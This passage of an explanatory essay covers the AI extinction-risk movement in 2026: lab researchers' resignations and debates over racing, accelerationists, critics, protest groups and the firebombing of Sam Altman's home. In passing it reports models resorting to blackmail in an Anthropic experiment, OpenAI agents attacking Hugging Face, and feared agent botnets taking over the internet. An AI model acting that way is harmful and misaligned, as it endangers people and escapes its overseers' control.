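The same blogger calls rationalism "a religion that flatters itself that it's a philosophy", and the community does resemble a religion in some ways. It has a founder, a large body of his writings, and a belief that history will soon end. It also once had a vision of something like heaven. Yudkowsky told Marantz that between the ages of 16 and 20 he had assumed AI would be "great fun for everyone forever".

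The comparison to preachers who announce the end of the world fits people who are nearly certain of extinction better than those who put the chance at, say, 15 percent, because such preachers usually present the end as certain. Doomers also appeal to evidence that anyone can examine. Hinton and Bengio came to fear AI after long careers outside the group houses, so the community's social life can't account for everyone who shares its view. Even a perfect resemblance wouldn't show that the belief is false. People also talked about the end of the world in 1962, when nuclear war was a real danger.

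Apocalyptic groups often survive a failed prophecy by choosing a new date. Some doomers will also have made a failed prediction if AI hasn't replaced the researchers at any AI company by the end of 2028. They could reasonably choose a later date if they also explained their mistake and asked whether it had raised their p(doom).

Critics who call the whole community a cult often mention the Zizians, a small group around a blogger known as Ziz. The group came out of the Bay Area rationalist scene but turned against its institutions, and police arrested four members after a protest at a CFAR event in 2019. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont between 2022 and 2025. The dead include a landlord, a US Border Patrol agent and two of the group's own members, and prosecutors have charged several people with murder. The group shared the wider community's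 fear of AI, but most rationalists don't accept its militant veganism, its theory that the two halves of a brain can be separate people, or its doctrine of never giving in to threats.

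## Why do people who fear extinction work at AI companies?

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, Evan Hubinger chose to stay there, and Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. All three fear a catastrophe from AI.

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, not safer. On 8 September he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound moderate in the press admit their fear in private. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could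 Kill Us* quotes his comparison of the two companies. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

According to Gizmodo, Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same. Coxon also told CNN that there was no risk of extinction yet, because existing models weren't intelligent enough. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners.

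Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". That decade runs to 2036, so the figure doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is by Coxon's date. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, added that his impression was that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

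Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he now sits on the foundation's board and on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. He can observe meetings of the company's own board but can't vote. He also advises the US government on AI, and in that job he will take no part in decisions about OpenAI or in evaluating any AI models.

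In his statement, Christiano put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the results of a precise model. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

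Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply as two responses to the same dilemma. Everyone involved seems to believe the danger is real, but nobody thinks they can stop developing AI alone, because whoever worries least would then take the lead.

### "It's happening anyway"

The most common reason for staying is that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, makes this argument for the whole company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that if Anthropic didn't build AI, humanity would either lose the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. An employee can reason similarly that if she leaves, the company will hire someone else, who may worry less.

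But if she is that easy to replace, most of the good she does would also happen without her. She needs to do something her replacement wouldn't. An alignment researcher can plausibly claim this, because few people have the training and the company might spend the money on something else if she left. A pretraining researcher would find it harder to claim, because the company would look for a replacement who was just as good at making models more capable.

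Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should quietly keep working because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment "to call for different conditions". A company can replace one researcher much more easily than several hundred who make the same demand. He also thought people at Anthropic sometimes had an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. If every company overestimates how fast or how careless its rivals are, they will all go faster than any of them needs to. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and competition from Anthropic is now one of OpenAI's main reasons to hurry.

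MIRI's answer, which Yudkowsky and Soares give in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone no matter who built it. If that is true, a careful company gains nothing by winning the race. So anyone who stays at a company to help a careful developer win has to believe that careful developers would face a much lower risk than careless ones.

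Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Hubinger admits that there is no plan for superintelligence. This doesn't contradict Amodei, because something can be possible before anyone knows how to do it, but it means Amodei is relying on research that nobody has done yet.

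Coxon also raised an objection that would apply even if Amodei were right about the odds. He called Anthropic's entry into the race "a hubristic gamble" that people shouldn't launch "from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat. A company might honestly conclude that joining the race lowers everyone's risk of death, and still have no right to make that decision for everyone.

### Access to the strongest models

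People also stay because safety researchers need to study the most capable models, which the AI companies have. Amodei says this is why a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying their alignment would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

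Outsiders can get some of this access without joining a company, as METR's staff have at Anthropic. But Mowshowitz reports that evaluators are not getting everything the term "employee-like access" suggests, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. Employees therefore still have an advantage.

The advantage justifies studying existing models but not building stronger ones. If today's models offer almost endless material to study, researchers won't need stronger ones for some time. Amodei now accepts much of this. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could "greatly reduce the risk", provided researchers used the time for alignment.

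Access is also of limited use if a company's leaders don't act on what their researchers find. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 after a long disagreement with its leaders about priorities. He accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left the same month. Several more safety researchers resigned from leading companies in 2026, according to Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

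These departures show that some insiders found they had too little influence, but not how common that is, because a researcher who persuades her company to delay a model may never be able to talk about it. People who leave can usually speak more freely, which was one of Geoffrey Hinton's reasons for resigning from Google in 2023. But Hubinger was a current employee when he said publicly that his company had no plan for superintelligence.

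### Setting an example

Amodei's main argument for Anthropic is that a careful company makes its competitors more careful. He calls this a "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) explains how it works through hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

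Outsiders can't check most of these cases, but one happened in public. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's example probably helped, though OpenAI was also under pressure because its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

Amodei says a leading company has the most influence over its rivals, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this acceleration outweighs the benefit. Anthropic's rivals copy its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate, and they also try to match its models. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example, though a less influential one.

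Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this or why he would then stop. The second doubt is more serious, because Anthropic's rivals would presumably still be building then, and anyone who wanted to continue could use the argument Anthropic uses today.

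### How much good would make up for going faster?

A company that speeds up AI can still reduce the overall danger if it makes AI safe enough to compensate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a careful company, superintelligence would arrive in ten years with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The company's work makes it arrive sooner, and each year of lost safety research adds 3 percentage points to the risk. To reduce the overall danger, the company would have to lower the risk by more than 3 points for each year lost.

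If the company brings the date forward by a year, the risk rises to 23 percent. To undo the harm, its safety practices have to lower the risk by 3 points if they spread to all its rivals. But suppose they help only if the company builds superintelligence first, and it has a one-in-three chance of doing so. They would then have to lower the risk in that case by 9 points, from 23 percent to 14, because a third of 9 is 3.

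| How much sooner superintelligence arrives | Risk before any improvement | Reduction needed if every company copies the safety practices | Reduction needed if they help only when the careful company is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 21.5% | 1.5 points (7% of the risk) | 4.5 points (21%) |
| 1 year | 23% | 3 points (13%) | 9 points (39%) |
| 2 years | 26% | 6 points (23%) | 18 points (69%) |

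So the case for Anthropic depends heavily on whether the race to the top works. If rivals copy its safety practices, a modest improvement in safety can justify a fairly large acceleration of AI development. If they don't, Anthropic has to be far safer than they are to justify the same acceleration.

The same calculation applies to a single employee. If she brings superintelligence forward by one day, she adds about 1 in 12,000 to the risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, that equals about 670,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, which her safety work has to offset. She could reply that an earlier arrival would also save lives. Amodei feels this strongly, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But about 170,000 people die each day, so even if AI ended all death, arriving a day sooner would save fewer lives than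 the expected 670,000 lost. The comparison reverses if a year of safety research lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, at least for someone who leaves out future generations.

Amodei has said that one or two extra years could "greatly reduce the risk", which suggests that a company that shortens that time by a year now would have to do a lot of good to make up for it. But his comparison with bacteria suggests that Anthropic did less harm if it sped up AI development before 2024, when safety researchers could learn little from the models. That defence covers only research. Governments didn't need advanced models to start writing laws or negotiating with China, and Amodei agrees that the public needs more time to decide how people should use AI.

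### What insiders have asked for

Some employees have looked for an option between resigning and saying nothing. In late July 2026, Ghaffary reports, more than 1,000 people across the major AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development. Someone could sign it without wanting an immediate slowdown.

Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay and wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

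He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators permanently, as some banks have regulators working alongside their staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competitors can't legally make such agreements alone. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but the American and Chinese governments were much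 less welcoming.

Amodei's November essay also outlines a law that would require companies to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, admit evaluators, obey a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, and pace the development of the most capable models. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the requirements would constrain companies. He fears that a company could satisfy the law with a risk report written for that purpose, and he accuses Anthropic of already keeping one safety framework for California's regulators and another that it takes seriously.

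Insiders still disagree about how much to slow AI development. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, and he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, since that would remove his worry about authoritarian states. Coxon has suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Christiano thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require domestic and international coordination, but that companies can do a lot by themselves before then, including slowing down.

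These proposals can sound alike but differ over whether to slow the release of models or their development. An Anthropic spokesperson told Ghaffary that the industry should find a lawful way to "pace how we release powerful models". A company could delay every release and still train stronger models as fast as it liked, so delays alone would not prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test inside OpenAI. Amodei's essays are about the pace of development, which is what worries Coxon and Hubinger.

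### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics think insiders talk about extinction because it is good for business, since a product that might end the world sounds too powerful to ignore. Axios reports the accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI use such warnings to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Both companies were preparing to go public when Coxon resigned. Ghaffary describes a related suspicion that executives stress the danger to present themselves as the best people to manage it.

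Amodei says that a reputation for responsibility has helped Anthropic recruit. He also writes that a coordinated slowdown would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He means this as a reason for companies to agree to a slowdown, but a smaller rival might well see it as a plan to keep the leaders ahead.

Several facts don't fit the theory. Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no shares, because employees receive their first shares after six. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised it at least as harshly as Anthropic. He also said executives play down their fears in public, whereas advertisers would exaggerate them. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the Axios reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened.

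The warnings may also badly hurt the companies. Big Technology points out that politicians responded to them by calling for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. OpenAI says it has paused some of its training because of safety concerns. Amodei wants any federal law to let states pass stricter rules and keep companies liable for the harm they cause. A company that wanted favorable regulation would be more likely to ask Congress to override state laws and limit its liability.

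Amodei hasn't consistently promoted talk of doom. In January 2026 he told readers to avoid "doomerism", which he described as thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was using the word as a slur against people who were more worried than he was. By September, Amodei was complaining that people also accused Anthropic of "doomerism".

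So the warnings are very unlikely to be mainly a sales technique, though some people benefit from giving them. Big Technology mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups for employees who speak out. A researcher can sincerely fear extinction and also enjoy the attention. The same is true of executives, who have much more money at stake.

The science writer Philip Ball makes a more careful accusation in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, one that doesn't require anyone to be lying. He thinks the technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. On this view, AI seems dangerous to them because they think so highly of their own work. Coxon's lost shares show that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong, so they don't answer Ball. Ball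 is also right that journalists too readily assumed that the people who make AI know best whether it will kill everyone.

But Ball goes further and says the industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. The fear is older than the companies, and Ball himself mentions two people outside the industry who spread it, Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

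## How do opponents, the public and politicians respond to the warnings?

People who reject the warnings often disagree with one another as much as with the doomers. Accelerationists think advanced AI will do so much good that slowing it down would be a terrible mistake. Other critics think AI is already hurting people and that talk of extinction helps the companies responsible. Some AI researchers doubt that today's methods can produce anything that could take over the world.

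### The case for going faster

Marc Andreessen, the investor who complained that warnings of extinction contain no testable hypothesis, also thinks delaying AI would kill people, because AI could speed up medical research that saves lives. He and other supporters of e/acc also argue that a government would need oppressive powers to enforce a halt. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) quotes his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which calls for "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

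Whether delaying AI would save lives overall depends on the size of the extinction risk. About 0.8 percent of people die each year. Even if AI could have prevented all those deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Yann LeCun puts the whole risk below 0.01 percent, so by his estimate a one-year delay could not reach that threshold. For someone who puts the risk at 20 percent, the delay would have to remove only a twenty-fifth of it.

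Doomers have a fairly good answer on enforcement, at least for now. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres of specialised chips, so a government could inspect a handful of companies and leave everyone else's computers alone. This answer gets weaker as better algorithms let people do more with less hardware. Paul Christiano wants the companies to stop working on such algorithms, but a government that tried to impose this on everybody would have to police research. The accelerationists' objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent worldwide ban than against audits of a few large firms.

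### People who welcome the machines

Most accelerationists expect people to benefit from AI, but Nick Land, a philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, expects it to replace us. "Nothing human makes it out of the near future," he said in a 1994 talk. He thinks commerce and technology drive each other in a loop that people can't control, and that this loop is using humanity to build machine intelligence. The word "accelerationism" began in 2008 as another academic's label for Land's ideas. By 2022, some people in Silicon Valley were calling for "effective accelerationism". Andreessen has called Land his favourite philosopher.

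In early 2026 about a hundred people came to a San Francisco mansion to welcome Land to the city. Many of those who sat with him around a fire pit afterwards said they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The New Yorker's reporter was struck by how unsure they seemed about what they were building, and their presence doesn't mean they want humanity to end. The musician Grimes told Land she felt an urge to make it all stop. He predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

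Land's forecast is close to Yudkowsky's, so the two differ mainly over whether anyone should resist. Doomers answer that companies are choosing to build these systems and could choose not to. Because of the orthogonality thesis, they see no reason to expect AI to be a worthy successor. They also fear that an AI could talk people into welcoming their own replacement.

### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

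Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of AI, and the technology critic Paris Marx think talk of extinction distracts from surveillance, working conditions and data centres. According to Wennerberg, Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products sound powerful and their ordinary harms sound small. The audience at a talk about Marx's book *Hyperscale* laughed when Wennerberg asked why San Francisco's extinction activists had so little to do with people who protest against data centres.

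In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, says that money going to both the safety movement and its opponents has polarised the field. She says officials now either embrace "AI safety" or push back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

Doomers reply that people can worry about both, and that independent audits and whistleblower protection would help with both. The public doesn't seem very distracted. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The finding is more credible because the group's members would presumably have preferred a different result. The critics have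 a stronger case that the warnings distract officials and donors, which the finding doesn't address.

The two groups also want different things. A data centre that runs today's chatbots may annoy its neighbours and raise their electricity bills without adding much to the risk of extinction. Many doomers would like someone to build superintelligence eventually. Wennerberg points out that the AI Futures Project describes a future in which people never build it, but prefers one in which they spend until 2040 making sure it is safe and then build it. People who object to the technology itself may see that as a slower version of the companies' plan.

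### Doubts about the technology

LeCun, who is famous for his work on neural networks, doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. *On AI Doom*, published about a month after the attacks on Altman's home, presents a similar argument and then the case against it.

Until about 2024, models improved mainly because companies trained them on more text, and usable text is running out. Companies have since relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. The essay borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that improvement from reinforcement learning can't continue at the same pace. Suppose reinforcement learning starts out using a thousandth as much computing power as the initial training. Increasing it a thousandfold makes the two equal, which only doubles the total. Companies have already gained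 one large improvement from this kind of increase, but the next thousandfold increase would multiply the total by about 500.

The essay's sceptic adds that practice at mathematics seems to do little to improve a model's ability in other fields, such as law, and that people can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples while models still struggle to. The sceptic says test scores keep rising because the tests resemble the exercises that companies train on. If that is true, good scores can't refute the sceptic's argument. It would also help explain why Ramez Naam found AI much weaker at real work than at tests.

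But researchers have repeatedly done what sceptics said was impossible. Models can already learn from material in a prompt without any change to their weights. An AI may not need to learn as efficiently as a brain, because millions of copies could pool what they learn.

The writer is about 85 percent sure that present methods won't lead to AGI, but expects someone to find better ones eventually. For the next ten years, the writer estimates a 15 percent chance of reaching AGI with present methods, a 25 percent chance of reaching it through a breakthrough or two, and a 60 percent chance that nobody succeeds. So even someone who accepts most of the sceptical case can see a 40 percent chance of AGI within a decade.

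Doomers can accept much of this too. If LeCun is right about language models, humanity has more time, which is what most of them want. But the eventual system might still be dangerous. A new design might be easier to control, as LeCun hopes, or it might make much of today's safety research useless. His objection is a good reason to doubt forecasts for 2027, but a much weaker reason to think the risk over a century is close to zero.

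### How doomers try to reach the public

For a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging universities, think tanks and other elite institutions to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. More recently, the movement has tried to reach the general public through books such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the documentary *The AI Doc*, and many online videos.

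The Frame Fellowship supports experienced video makers for eight weeks. In that time, 60 percent of what they make must be about AI's effects on society, which can mean job losses as well as extinction. The dozen or so fellows at one closing event in Berkeley included former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about novels. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told them there was plenty of research on how AI can evade control but too few people to explain it. When he talks to strangers in bars and airports, he drops the jargon and tells them "I think we might all die", and they usually want to hear more.

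Paying established creators gets these ideas in front of far more people than the groups can reach alone. The videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

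None of these figures shows that anyone changed their mind. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's popular science show, which 1.8 million people watched, but Green still leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about the Anthropic experiment in which models resorted to blackmail. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", citing a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it then got 10 million views. Fear evidently makes people click, but a viewer who later learns how carefully the researchers had arranged the experiment may trust the next warning less.

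The survey at Nate Soares's Harvard talk is better evidence of persuasion, at least among people who are new to the subject.

Wennerberg thinks the researchers' tone is part of the problem. Most people who believed they had a good chance of dying within a year would be frantic, he writes, so a carefully qualified post about it sounds insincere. Evan Hubinger mentioned the possible death of everyone lightly, as a piece of trivia about his colleagues. Researchers stay calm because they think it helps them reason, and a hysterical forecaster would hardly be more believable. Still, outsiders who judge sincerity by behaviour will find the protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates more convincing.

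### PauseAI and Stop AI

The two best-known protest groups have similar names but very different methods. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, and its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, leads the separate American organisation from Berkeley. It holds legal demonstrations, lobbies members of Congress and vets its volunteers.

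Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner belonged to PauseAI until they began pushing for civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. They then founded Stop AI, and Reichstadter later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. In November 2025 a member of the group's legal defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

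That same month, Stop AI temporarily fell apart. Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence and allegedly assaulted another leader during the argument. OpenAI then told staff at its headquarters to stay inside, because callers had warned police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, and its current leaders say they are committed to nonviolence.

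### What the public wants

In surveys, most Americans are pessimistic about AI and support government rules for it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), their pessimism is mostly about more immediate problems, such as automation at work and harm to human relationships.

Someone who ranks extinction last among her worries may still be quite worried about it, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the worries are. Majority support for regulation also doesn't mean that most people share the doomers' view. Someone can support rules because a chatbot gave her son bad advice, or because a data centre is being built near her home.

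A recent declaration on AI policy, with demands such as "Keeping Humans In Charge", won support from Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders, who agree on little else. The Future of Life Institute's head of communications is proud of that list. But these supporters don't necessarily fear that AI will cause human extinction, and a law that satisfied them might protect jobs and children without restricting the development of superintelligence.

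### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco that belong to Altman, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document on him. Nobody was hurt.

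This account comes from an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). It sets out the government's allegations, and the law presumes Moreno-Gama innocent. The first part of Moreno-Gama's document, "Your Last Warning", states that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and lists the names and addresses of people who appear to be AI executives and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". The second part is about "our impending extinction", and the third is a letter to Altman in case he survived.

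State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, charges that could bring 19 years to life in prison, according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He also faces federal charges over the fire and the device. The federal prosecutor said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

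The suspect's public defender calls the attack on Sam Altman's home essentially a property crime and says prosecutors brought heavier charges to please Altman, according to Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026). The suspect pleaded not guilty. In July his defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Police had also been looking for a young woman who phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

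The second attack that people often mention, two days after the first, may have had nothing to do with AI. Security officers at Altman's home heard a gunshot as a car stopped outside, and police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. Police later released both, and prosecutors had charged neither when Metro Weekly (2026) reported on the case. Police gave no motive and didn't mention Altman in their announcement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026).

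### Do the warnings share the blame?

Within days of the firebombing, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that doomers should look at "what they have helped incite". He called the attack the logical outcome of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that ideas like theirs "do have consequences". Altman first linked the attack to an "incendiary" magazine article about him, then said he regretted the word.

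Moreno-Gama had engaged with the movement's ideas. Posts on a Substack account in his name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". PauseAI says none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he had no other role in the group. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told that it would, and stopped posting.

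Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, argues that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. A Substack essay summarised by The AI Daily Brief presents this as a problem of logic: if everyone is about to die, what moral rule allows a person to do no more than write articles about it?

Doomers oppose violence on practical as well as moral grounds. Killing an executive wouldn't stop his company, let alone its rivals, for the same reason that one researcher's resignation doesn't. It would also wreck the movement's chances of getting the laws and treaties it wants, which depend on governments and companies trusting one another. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post had already warned against such schemes on moral grounds. These arguments are sound, but a frightened and possibly ill 20-year-old may not hear them,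 because slogans about certain death reach more people than the reasoning that follows them.

The journalist Robert Wright, in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026), thinks people aren't morally responsible for violence they neither urged nor intended, but that others may fairly ask which kinds of speech make it more likely. He would ask the same about the conduct of Silicon Valley's leaders. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $50 million to a political group that fights AI regulation. Wright sees no reason to treat the book as a bigger cause of violence than the impression that rich men are blocking any peaceful remedy.

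Other evidence also makes it hard to blame only the doomers. AI executives have said similar things, and Altman joked in 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime. A few days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and the councillor found a note under his doormat reading "No data centers". If the note explains the shooting, anger about AI can turn violent without any theory of extinction. The doomers' ideas evidently shaped what Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote, but nobody can know whether he would have been harmless without them, especially if he was psychotic.

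PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute immediately condemned the attack. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, said the safety community was not to blame. But he said that arguments about stakes this high can be taken as an excuse for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort". Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI thinks organised protest helps by giving people an alternative to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly agrees. He says the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints, and he advises engaging with groups critical of AI instead of dismissing them.

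### Washington's answer

By the spring of 2026 both sides were preparing to spend heavily on politics. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse "doomers" of holding America back and of wanting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, who used to be Trump's chief adviser on AI, started his own group and blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology.

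In September, the subject reached many people who had never heard of p(doom). After Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's first essay, Altman wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

Many listeners were suspicious. Amodei had asked the government to waive competition law so that the companies could coordinate, and Gazetteer SF's *What should we make of the AI doomsday campaign?* (2026) describes this as a request to form a legal cartel. Both conservatives and progressives began to talk of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Their suspicion is reasonable, but rivals can't agree to slow down together without some such permission, so we would expect sincere executives to make the same request as cynical ones.

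Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported that month. The White House wouldn't consider slowing down. Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press.

On the same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The auditors resemble the outside evaluators Amodei had proposed, but none of the measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. A legal limit on that pace was still a proposal when Amodei published his second essay in November.
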